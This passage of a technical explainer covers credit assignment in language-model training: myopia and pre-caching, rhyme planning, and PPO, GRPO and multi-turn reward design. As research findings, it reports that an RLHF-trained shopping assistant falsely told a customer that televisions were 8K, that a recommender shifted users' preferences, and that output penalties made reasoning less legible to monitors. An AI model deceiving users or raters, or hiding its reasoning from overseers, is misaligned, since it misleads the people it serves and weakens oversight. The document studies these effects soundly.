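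The stop-gradient in the concert example also removes a path while keeping the score. Decoupled approval does something similar for policy gradients, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that it is a special case of their framework. The difficulty is estimating what value the delicate variable would have taken. Experiments alone can't determine this for effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

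The agent may also change the delicate variable as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, the path-specific score slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

### What the diagrams assume about the learner

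A control incentive is defined in terms of optimal policies, so the diagrams describe where training would end up if it fully maximized the rewards in the window. They do not show what a learner picks up along the way.

Kenton and colleagues also assume that each agent chooses the best available policy in every situation, given the other agents' policies. If several policies are equally good, the agent must always pick the same one, so that it doesn't switch for no reason. Ties are common with short windows, because two commands may lead to the same R₁ but very different files at step three, and a one-step window scores them equally.

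Kenton and colleagues also assume that an agent doesn't use its own decision rule to influence another agent's. In one of their examples, each of two agents makes a decision that affects only the other's utility, so no path runs from the first agent's decision to its own utility. But the second agent adapts to the first agent's decision rule, so the first could gain by adopting a rule that leads the second to make choices that benefit it. They leave open which learners would do this. A similar possibility arises if the diagram has one agent per time step and today's behaviour affects what tomorrow's agent learns.

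A learner can also behave differently from what the diagram predicts because its updates don't find the best choice within the window, as when Q-learning with a discount factor of zero learns to give.

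## What next-token loss credits

In the coding agent example, a command affects later rewards by changing the files. A language model's predictions in pretraining don't change the text that follows, because that text already exists. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to pick a word that would make later words easier to predict. But it does adjust the computation behind each prediction to reduce losses many tokens later.

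### Teacher forcing

After each prediction in pretraining, the model continues from the next token in the document, even if it would have written a different one. Engineers call this *teacher forcing*.

Suppose that after a certain opening, 60 per cent of documents continue with token A and 40 per cent with token B. After A, four tokens are equally likely, so the lowest possible average loss on the next token is 1.39. After B, the next token is always the same, so the loss can be 0. A model that gives B its true probability of 40 per cent has an average loss of 0.67 on the first token and 0.83 on the second.

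The model might give B a probability of 69 per cent to avoid the hard continuation. Its loss on the first token rises to 0.85, and its loss on the second stays at 0.83 because the documents contain A as often as before. If the text instead continued from the model's own token, and the trainer credited the first prediction with the loss that followed, the second loss would drop to 0.43 and 69 per cent would give the lowest total.

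Teacher forcing therefore removes the kind of incentive that made the concert forecaster report 0 or 1. It also means pretraining doesn't directly correct habits that cause trouble only when the model reads its own output, such as getting stuck repeating a sentence.

### Credit through hidden states

Most language models are transformers, which compute a list of numbers, called a hidden state, in each layer at each position in the text. An operation called attention lets the computation at one position use the hidden states of earlier positions. The prediction of token 50 can therefore depend on what the network computed at token 10, and the gradient of the loss on token 50 flows back into that computation.

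At each position, the model's prediction affects one loss, while its hidden state affects that loss and every later one in the same training sequence.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate these effects by imagining that each position has its own copy of the parameters. Let θᵢ be the copy at position i, and let ℓⱼ be the expected loss on the prediction at position j. Because attention only looks back, ℓⱼ depends on the copies from θ₁ to θⱼ. In the real network all the copies are the same, so the full gradient is the sum

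∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ, for all j ≥ i

The terms with i = j are the *diagonal* terms, which adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction made there. The *off-diagonal* terms, with i < j, adjust it to improve later predictions. A sequence with 64 predictions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, but the off-diagonal terms can still add up to a smaller part of the gradient. In the language model Pythia-410M, the diagonal part was larger throughout training.

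Researchers can often read information about later tokens from a model's hidden states. Wu and colleagues consider two explanations:

- *Pre-caching* means that the network computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the prediction there.
- *Breadcrumbs* are features that the network computes for the current prediction and that also happen to help later ones.

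For example, working out that "bank" means a river bank helps predict both the next word and words several sentences later, so this computation could be a breadcrumb. When the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, looking up the tower's city does little to help predict that the next word is "is". A network that looks it up anyway is probably pre-caching the city for later words.

To measure pre-caching, they used *myopic training*, which puts a stop-gradient on earlier hidden states to remove the off-diagonal terms. Each position can still read earlier states and learn how to use them, but its loss can't change how the network computes them. The *myopia gap* is the difference between the lowest losses that a myopic model and an ordinary one can reach.

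A model is myopic here if, with the earlier hidden states held fixed, no change to the current computation would improve the current predictions overall. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training produces a myopic model if the loss is strongly convex and meets some further conditions. Neural networks don't generally meet these conditions, so a gap measured between two trained models is an estimate.

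### Measuring the gap

Wu and colleagues first designed a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position n has a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is xₙ when the switch is off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. So the network never needs sin(10xₙ) at position n, and at p = 0.01 there is only about a 10 per cent chance that at least one later position will need it.

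A two-layer network can compute one sine at each position and add up ten stored values when the switch is on. Without pre-caching, it has to compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder. The table shows the loss divided by p:

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic networks learned little about the sums. In the ordinary networks, the sine of xₙ was already present in the first layer at position n.

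Pre-caching also helped with multiplication. Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, either to five places or to ten. Padding zeros are trivial to predict, so the network can use those positions to prepare the answer. With the longer padding, the ordinary network's accuracy on five-digit multiplications rose to 99 per cent, while the myopic network's fell from 39 per cent to 5. They suggest that the longer input also made it harder for the myopic network to find the relevant digits.

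Ordinary language depends on pre-caching much less. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

Access to earlier states lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets about 94 per cent of that benefit from breadcrumbs alone. The myopic model does better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there is little to read from earlier positions, and worse later on.

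Pre-caching could also make current predictions worse by using up capacity. One experiment measured this effect by training another network to make only the current prediction, using earlier hidden states from the trained ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Wu and colleagues continued training the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 10 million sequences, both with and without the off-diagonal terms. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size. But all of these models started from ordinary pretrained parameters, which may already have relied on pre-caching, so part of the gap could come from having to switch methods. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment can't measure what a model prepares over thousands of tokens.

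A more recent result makes the relation to size less clear. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained very small models on simple children's stories, also in 64-token pieces. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53, a gap more than six times GPT-2's. But the data and the stop-gradient were both different. As Rofin and colleagues describe it, their stop-gradient also prevents later losses from training the weights that prepare earlier states for attention, while Wu and colleagues let those weights learn. So some of the larger gap may come from worse reading of earlier states, not from the loss of pre-caching.

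### Features that spread between positions

Even with a stop-gradient on earlier states, later losses can still affect them, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. Rofin and colleagues therefore divide the gradient for a hidden state into three parts. The *direct* part comes from the next prediction, and the *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions that use the state. The *shared* part comes from calculations that don't involve the state but change the parameters that produce it. The absent-minded driver learned to leave at the first exit in much the same way, because leaving at the second was rewarded.

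They applied this to a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Such a network keeps track of the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The direct part had no measurable effect on how the network learned those squares, while the pre-cached and shared parts both helped. The network also represented those squares less accurately than squares that mattered for the next move.

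In the children's stories, the models learned simple grammar equally well with and without pre-caching. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage was.

Rofin and colleagues also studied the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features that mostly affected later predictions were less useful than the others for reading off tokens up to five positions ahead. They should have been the most useful if pre-caching explained why hidden states contain information about future tokens, so the result supports the breadcrumbs explanation, at least over those short distances.

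### Planning a rhyme

Verse is a harder test, because a poet often has to choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time and changed the earlier words to fit. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

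Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn this into a definition with two conditions. *Forward planning* means that an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. *Backward planning* means that the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to think of "accountant" to know that the next word is "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest usually chose "an" when "an" was correct. Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

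In couplets, inserting a new rhyme at the end of the first line often changed the last word of the second in the larger models. But the words leading up to that last word didn't make the new rhyme any easier to complete, so there was little sign of backward planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of both kinds of planning across 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The studies steered the models and measured backward planning differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

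Finding a coming rhyme in a model's hidden state doesn't show that the model uses that state to produce the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in the largest models of three families. They replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of completions switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because these models relied on the rhyming word in the first line instead. Llama is more than twice the size of Gemma, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

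These experiments don't show which losses trained the models to plan. A poet who intends to end a line on "rabbit" picks the earlier words to lead up to it, so guessing "rabbit" at the line break helps a model predict the very next word. The diagonal terms can therefore reinforce that guess without any pre-caching, but the off-diagonal terms can reinforce it too, because a guess stored at the line break helps predict "rabbit" at the end. Intervening on the finished model shows that it uses the guess, but either kind of credit could have produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku is even weaker evidence about next-token loss, because developers usually train chatbots with rewards as well.

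How much a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models trained on next-token loss carry a lot of information about distant tokens on path-finding tasks. On text from a formal grammar, that information decreases steadily with distance.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan. If a model predicts "a" because it hasn't planned for "accountant", it is penalized for that one prediction, but it then continues from the document's "an". When a model has to continue from its own "a", the mistake also makes the later text worse, so they expect reinforcement learning on a model's own text to encourage more planning.

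### Three meanings of "myopic"

People who argue about whether language models are myopic often mean different things by the word. At least three properties are involved.

Next-token training doesn't make a model myopic in the sense of never representing the future, because thinking ahead can improve the current prediction. To predict a strong chess player's next move, it helps to work out how the opponent will reply.

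A model could instead be myopic because training shapes each computation only for the next prediction. Ordinary transformers aren't myopic in this sense either, because the off-diagonal terms also train earlier computations to reduce the loss on later tokens. If capacity is limited, training can give up some accuracy on an easy token to prepare for a hard one later. Unlimited capacity would make this tradeoff unnecessary, and it was already small in GPT-2.

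The third property is that training gives the model no incentive to choose outputs for their effects. This one does hold in pretraining, as long as the documents don't depend on the model. It fails if developers train the model on text it helped produce, such as a filtered selection of its own answers.

A small network shows how the second and third properties differ. It summarises an input x as f(x). One part, g₁, uses the summary to predict a value z₁. Another part, g₂, uses the summary and the true z₁ to predict a second value, z₂. Both prediction errors train f, so the summary may leave out details that would help predict z₁ to make room for details that help predict z₂. But the network isn't trained to distort its prediction of z₁ to make z₂ easier to predict, because g₂ doesn't receive that prediction. If g₂ received the prediction instead of the true z₁, and the gradient could flow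 through it, training could favour such a distortion.

The third property limits a model's behaviour less than it may seem to. A model that predicts what an ambitious politician will write next has to produce text aimed at gaining power, even though training never credited the model for gaining any.

### Prompts without a loss

In instruction fine-tuning, engineers usually mask the loss on the user's prompt, so the model isn't trained to predict those tokens. It still reads them, and the loss on the reply trains the computation it performs on them.

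Take the prompt "Name a fruit" and the reply "An apple", with each word as one token. The table lists the tokens whose losses can credit the computation at each position:

| Position | Pretraining | Myopic training | Fine-tuning with a masked prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | a, fruit, An, apple | a | An, apple |
| a | fruit, An, apple | fruit | An, apple |
| fruit | An, apple | An | An, apple |
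| An | apple | apple | apple |

With the mask, the loss leaves out the predictions made at "Name" and at the first "a". The computation there gets credit only for helping to predict the reply, which is pre-caching. If the trainer also used the stop-gradients of myopic training, the two positions would get no credit at all, and the model's processing of them would change only through updates to the parameters they share with other positions.

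The same holds for conversations with several turns. If only the last reply has a loss, the model's computation during its earlier replies gets credit for helping predict the last one. If every reply has a loss, the computation during the first reply gets credit for helping predict both that reply and all the later ones. In both cases, the user's messages come from the dataset, so a first reply gets no credit if it would have led a real user to ask an easier second question.

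### Scheduled sampling

With teacher forcing, a model always continues from correct text in training, but in use it continues from its own output, where one error can lead to others. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) tried to fix this mismatch in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They first gave the network the true previous token as input, then, as training went on, increasingly often replaced it with a token the network had generated. They report significant improvements on several tasks, and the method was part of their winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest.

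Scheduled sampling lets the model's output affect its later inputs, and therefore its later losses, but the output gets no credit for those losses. Drawing a token is a random choice from a list, and ordinary differentiation can't pass through that choice, so it acts like a stop-gradient.

Suppose the prompt is again "Name a fruit", the document's reply is "A pear", and the model draws "An". The trainer feeds "An" back in, but the next target is still "pear". The update makes "pear" more likely after "An", which teaches the model to write "An pear". It also makes "A" more likely after the prompt, because "A" is the target there. The loss that "An" caused on the next token doesn't affect this second change.

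The model practises continuing after its own mistakes but gets no credit for avoiding the ones that most increase later loss. For example, if the model chooses "An" before "pear", then to credit that choice for the loss on "pear", the trainer would have to multiply the gradient of the log-probability of "An" by that loss, as a policy-gradient update does.

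## Reward for a single response

If a model wrote "An" before "pear", scheduled sampling did not penalize "An" for the trouble it caused on the next token. Training on whole responses takes such effects into account, because a policy-gradient update makes every token more or less likely according to one score for the whole response. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard loop, in which the trainer samples several responses to each prompt in a batch and takes a few update steps before sampling again.

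The next prompt doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so each token is scored only on the reward from that token to the end of the response. Lambert describes two framings, one that treats the whole response as a single action with one reward, and one that treats each token as an action whose state is the text so far. Without discounting, every token is scored on the same reward in both framings, but they suggest different ways of dividing it among the tokens.

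### A first word that pays off later

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model starts its reply with either a number or "First", in which case it works through the steps. It gets the right answer 30 per cent of the time when it starts with a number and 80 per cent when it starts with "First". The example replies used for fine-tuning all have the right answer, but only 10 per cent of them start with "First".

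Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability of starting with "First". Next-token loss on the example replies pushes θ by 0.1 − p on average, so p settles at 10 per cent. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the expected score is 0.3 + 0.5p and the average push on θ is 0.5p(1 − p).

| Probability of "First" | Push from next-token loss | Push from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | +0.045 |
| 50% | −0.4 | +0.125 |
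| 90% | −0.8 | +0.045 |

Next-token loss trains the model to choose a first word that matches the examples. The reward trains it to choose a first word that leads to a right answer, even if that word, such as "First", contains no part of the answer.

This credit depends on how the model currently continues the response. If it were still bad at long multiplication and answered correctly only 20 per cent of the time after writing "First", the same reward would push it towards starting with a number. Training on the later tokens could reverse that push by making the model better at the steps, provided it still wrote "First" often enough to practise them.

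The undiscounted score also gives the model no incentive to be brief, just as the robot got the same reward however long it took to escape the maze. Designers who want short responses have to add something to the score. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes S-GRPO, a method that gives a right answer less reward the later the model stops reasoning. Lambert recommends penalizing responses that hit the length limit before they finish, because reward models score unfinished text unpredictably. With that penalty, early tokens get credit for helping the response finish in time.

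### How PPO divides the score

PPO needs a reward for each token, but the reward model gives only one score, R. The usual solution, as Shen and colleagues explain, is to put R on the last token and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model on every token:

rₜ = −β log(π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)), plus R if yₜ is the last token

Here π(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, π_ref(yₜ) is the probability the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gave a token 60 per cent and the starting model would have given it 30 per cent, the penalty at β = 0.1 is about 0.07. The trainer computes these rewards once, when the model writes the response, and treats them as constants during the updates.

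A critic then estimates the final score from each unfinished response, whereas the reward model scores only complete ones. Lambert illustrates this with a response that scores 0.73. The table treats his six estimates as belonging to six consecutive tokens and leaves out the drift penalty:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate before the token | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
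| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |

As in the daily choice, a lower λ makes the credit depend more on the critic's estimates.

The choice of λ matters more for long responses. At λ = 0.95, when the final score differs from the critic's prediction, only about 0.6 per cent of the difference reaches a token a hundred positions earlier. In a response of several thousand tokens, the opening therefore gets almost all its credit through the critic's estimates, and it gets almost none if the critic can't tell a promising opening from a poor one. Shen and colleagues mention VAPO, a method that adjusts λ to the length of the response.

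### Comparing responses in a group

The critic is usually about as large as the language model, and Shen and colleagues note that it becomes unstable when the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without one. The trainer samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their scores:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

Every token in response i gets the same advantage Âᵢ, so each step gets equal credit regardless of what it contributed to the outcome (*FIPO*, 2026).

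Giving every token in a response the same credit can still reinforce the steps that help. If a word such as "so" makes no difference to whether the answer is right, the updates to its probability cancel on average, like those from the inherited 10 in the daily choice, while the updates for a step that helps don't. Uniform credit does add noise, which researchers have tried to reduce by choosing which tokens to update. Shen and colleagues report that updating only the small share of tokens where the model was most uncertain works as well as updating all of them, or better.

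The group's mean works as a baseline even though it includes the response's own score. In a group of eight, subtracting the group's mean from a response's score gives exactly seven-eighths of what subtracting the mean of the other seven would give, so including the response's own score changes only the size of the update. Using the mean as a baseline assumes that the responses can't affect each other's scores.

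Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight when right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0:

| Right answers | Right, with division | Wrong, with division | Right, without | Wrong, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

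Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this step to avoid the bias. Lambert warns that skipping it also gives less weight to hard problems where only one attempt succeeded, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

With a reward model, division also removes the scale of the scores. Two responses that score 0.70 and 0.71 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two that score 0 and 1. A slight preference in the reward model can therefore affect the update as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If every response in the group gets the same score, the reward produces no update.

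None of this moves the end of the window. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this most directly, by rewriting the loss for one token in a form with the same gradient:

−Âᵢ · M · ⊥(ratio) · log π(yₜ)

The ratio of the token's new probability to its old one is PPO's correction for reused samples, and ⊥ is a stop-gradient. M is 1 for most tokens and 0 for those that clipping removes from the update because their probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. The software differentiates only the last factor, so the score multiplies the token's gradient. The ratio corrects for changes in the token's own probability but not in the probability of the text before it, and *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this omission as a source of bias.

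### Long responses and short ones

The trainer also has to combine the tokens' losses into one number. GRPO first averages over the tokens in each response, so that every response has the same total weight. A method called DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length. Lambert compares them on responses of four and seven tokens. Up to an overall scale, which acts like the step size, the weights on each token are:

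| Method | Token in the four-token response | Token in the seven-token response |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| DAPO | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Under GRPO's weighting, each token in a wrong 1,000-token response is discouraged a tenth as much as each token in a wrong 100-token response. Padding a wrong answer doesn't raise its score, so the model has no training incentive to pad, in the sense used here. But long wrong answers can persist because the updates discourage each of their tokens less.

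*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that when the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's weighting, its wrong responses tended to be longer than its right ones. The weighting may not explain the whole difference, because hard problems may also lead to longer attempts.

### Who pays for later drift

In PPO, the drift penalty is part of the reward, so an early token is penalized for all the drift that follows it. GRPO usually puts the penalty directly in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that these choices lead to different updates. One part of the penalty's full gradient changes each token's own penalty, and the other makes whole responses with high penalties less likely. Putting the penalty in the loss leaves out the second part.

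Suppose a response can open in two ways. After the first opening, the model continues as the starting model would. After the second, the log-ratios of the later tokens add up to 2. At β = 0.1, a penalty in the reward lowers the score credited to the second opening by 0.2. A penalty in the loss doesn't lower that score for the later drift, although it can pull the later tokens back towards the starting model.

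Shah and colleagues trained two language models to solve mathematics problems, placing the estimate of drift in either the reward or the loss. They tested two estimates, the plain log-ratio and the less noisy one that GRPO uses. Only the plain log-ratio in the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and it led to better results on mathematics and on unrelated science questions. In the loss, the plain log-ratio has no effect on average and made some runs unstable. GRPO's usual version, which puts the less noisy estimate in the loss, trained stably despite its bias.

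Many recent methods for training reasoning leave out the drift penalty. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026), for example, does so to encourage exploration. Without the penalty, an early token's influence on later tokens can raise or lower its reward only by changing the final score.

### What happens after the response

When a model is rewarded for a single response, the episode ends before the user replies. Suppose someone asks why an orchid is dying, and the model can either guess or ask what colour the roots are. Asking may lead to a much better diagnosis, but no user answers the question during training. The model also gets no credit if a real user would have come back the next day, or would have followed its advice and saved the plant.

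A rater can still guess at these things. If raters think a question about the roots would help, they prefer the response that asks it, the reward model learns to score such responses higher, and training favours asking. But, as with Carlsmith's overseer who forecasts the coins, a response is rewarded for raising the rater's estimate, and the plant's fate comes too late to correct that estimate. A response that makes the rater too optimistic therefore gets the same reward as one that justifies the same optimism.

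*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see each product's features, but the simulated customer had to rely on what the assistant told it. The customer's utility was 0 if it bought nothing, −1 if its purchase lacked a required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. As a Llama-2-7B model trained with PPO on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. In one case, the trained model told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options were 8K, when none were.

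Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and showed the rater how it turned out before asking for a rating. Utility and satisfaction now rose together. The rater no longer had to predict whether the television was 8K, so a false claim about it received less reward.

The raters in training were language models, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily human raters are misled. It does show that training can exploit a forecast that the response influences, even when the forecaster has no stake in the outcome. Real events didn't affect the score under the better method either, since both the purchase and its outcome were simulated. For a real purchase to count, the trainer would have to delay the score until the customer had used the product.

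### Reasoning and answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, divide the update accordingly. For a prompt x, reasoning z and an answer y with score R(y), the gradient is the average of

R(y) ∇log π(z|x) + R(y) ∇log π(y|x, z)

The first term changes the reasoning and the second changes the answer. Both use the same score, which depends only on the answer. Reasoning is reinforced for making a good answer more likely, so training can reinforce a flawed argument along with the correct number it happens to reach.

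In VeriFree, a method from Zhou and colleagues, the model writes only the reasoning, and the trainer attaches the correct answer from the dataset. The reward for the reasoning is the probability that the model then gives to that answer. Reasoning that leads to the right answer 80 per cent of the time gets 0.8, whereas ordinary training with a checker would give it 1 or 0, depending on which answer the model sampled. When only one answer counts as right, the average update is the same under both methods, but VeriFree's updates are less noisy. On the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.3 to 46.9 per cent, and ordinary training with a checker reached 47.0.

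VeriFree also multiplies the answer term by that probability. Some earlier methods give the answer term full weight regardless of the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples left and the right answer is 6, these methods still train the model to write "6" after it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

The same two terms show what happens when designers penalise something in the answer but not in the reasoning. Suppose an answer longer than a page receives a penalty of 1. The model plans its answer with either a detailed outline or a single sentence, and the answer is too long 80 per cent of the time after an outline and 30 per cent after a sentence. If the model writes an outline with probability p, the expected penalty is 0.3 + 0.5p. The average push towards outlines is −0.5p(1 − p), or −0.125 at p = 0.5. Training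 discourages outlines even though the scorer never reads them, because the plan affects the answer's length.

To remove this push, the trainer can leave the penalty C(y) out of the reasoning term, a remedy called *reward targeting*. If S(y) is the score for the task itself, the update becomes the average of

S(y) ∇log π(z|x) + (S(y) − C(y)) ∇log π(y|x, z)

An outline then gets credit for making the answer more accurate but no penalty for making it longer. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) also gives the two parts separate advantages, though for a different purpose. It samples several answers after each piece of reasoning, so that the reasoning's credit depends less on chance in any one answer.

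Even with reward targeting, training on the answer can affect the reasoning through a second path. The same parameters produce both, so an update that makes answers shorter can make the reasoning shorter too, just as the absent-minded driver's habit spread from the second exit to the first. In experiments, penalties on the output alone have made models' reasoning less informative to people monitoring it, through both paths. Closing the second path requires separate networks for the reasoning and the answer, so that updating one doesn't change the other's parameters.

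## Reward across many turns and long tasks

If the reward covers only a single response, a model that asks an orchid's owner what colour the roots are is scored before the owner can answer. Designers who want the model to benefit from asking have to continue the conversation, with a real or simulated user, and score more of it. Likewise, training an agent to run commands and use the results requires scoring more than its first response. In both cases, the score depends on text that the model only partly wrote.

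### Credit for words the model didn't write

Suppose the model reads a prompt x and writes a reply a₁, the user answers u, and the model writes a second reply a₂. The log-probability of this conversation is

log π(a₁|x) + log P(u|x, a₁) + log π(a₂|x, a₁, u)

The middle term describes how the user responds and, like the environment's terms in any policy gradient, drops out. If R is the score for the whole conversation, the update is therefore the average of

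R × [∇log π(a₁|x) + ∇log π(a₂|x, a₁, u)]

Engineers mask tool outputs in the same way. For example, in *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) train web-search agents and leave everything the tools return out of the loss. Without the mask, the software would treat the user's answer as text the model had written, and a high score would train the model to make up such answers.

Even with the mask, the model gets credit for causing the user's answer. Unlike the fixed user messages in instruction fine-tuning, u depends on a₁, and R depends on u. If a certain first reply tends to draw out useful answers, higher scores follow it, and the update makes that reply more likely. The gradient doesn't have to pass through the user, just as the concert forecaster trained with policy gradients could learn to influence ticket sales without a formula for them.

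### A clarifying question in numbers

Suppose half of all sick orchids have had too much water and half too little, and the colour of the roots usually shows which. The model can guess the cause or ask about the roots. After a guess, the user asks how to treat the plant, and the treatment is right half the time. After a question, the user describes the roots, and the treatment is right 90 per cent of the time. Simulated users rate each reply from 0 to 1, and the average ratings are:

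| First reply | Rating of first reply | Rating of second reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The question gets a low rating because it doesn't answer anything yet. If the model asks with probability p, the average push towards asking is p(1 − p) times the score for asking minus the score for not asking. When only the first rating counts for the first reply, this difference is −0.3, and the push at p = 0.5 is −0.075. When both ratings count, the difference is +0.1 and the push is +0.025. Counting the second rating therefore makes training encourage the question instead of discouraging it, even though the users and their ratings are the same. If the second rating is discounted, training encourages asking only when the discount factor is above 0.75.

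The result also depends on how the users in training respond. If half of real users would leave when asked a question, asking would earn an average reward of only 0.65, but training with simulated users who always answer would still favour asking.

### Comparing whole conversations

Early work on RLHF mostly compared single replies. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing complete conversations instead. It argues that a rater can't tell whether a clarifying question was better than a direct answer without seeing how the user responds and what the model does with the response.

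The experiment used two language models, one playing a teacher and the other a student. Each student learns best in a particular way, such as through discussion, and the teacher has to find out which. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, judged which of two finished conversations was better. A teacher with 3 billion parameters trained on whole conversations beat one trained on comparisons of single replies 82 per cent of the time. With 770 million parameters, it won only 55 per cent of the time.

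In another baseline, Shani and colleagues continued the conversation to its end from each of two possible replies, then asked which reply was better. This gives a reply credit for its later effects, but training on whole conversations still beat this method in about 59 per cent of comparisons under a different judge. They suggest that comparing replies this way becomes biased as the teacher changes, because an earlier version of the teacher wrote the rest of each conversation. The judges were also language models, so the percentages measure agreement with a model's preferences, not how much a real student would learn.

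*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) applies the idea to preferences that cover only two turns. Models trained this way did better than models trained on ordinary single-turn preferences, and could learn when a question was worth asking.

### Dividing the credit among turns

The simplest way to train on a long task is to give every token in every turn the same advantage, based on one final score. Training can then reinforce an early turn for anything that raises that score. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, calls this approach simple and robust, but slow to credit important early steps. A task with fifty turns produces only one score, so the update for turn 3 depends partly on luck in the other 49.

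Designers can reduce this noise by scoring individual turns. This shortens the window only if the trainer leaves later scores out of a turn's update. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, keep them in. Their version of GRPO gives turn k of K the advantage

Aₖ = Iₖ + αIₖ₊₁ + … + αᴷ⁻ᵏO

Each I term compares one turn's own reward with the rewards of alternative turns, O does the same for the final result, and α is a discount factor. When α is above 0, an early search gets credit both for its own result and for helping the agent answer correctly later.

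They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia once and then answer a question. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the correct one:

| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0% |
| Search and answer rewards merged into one score | 33% |
| Separate rewards for each turn | 50% |

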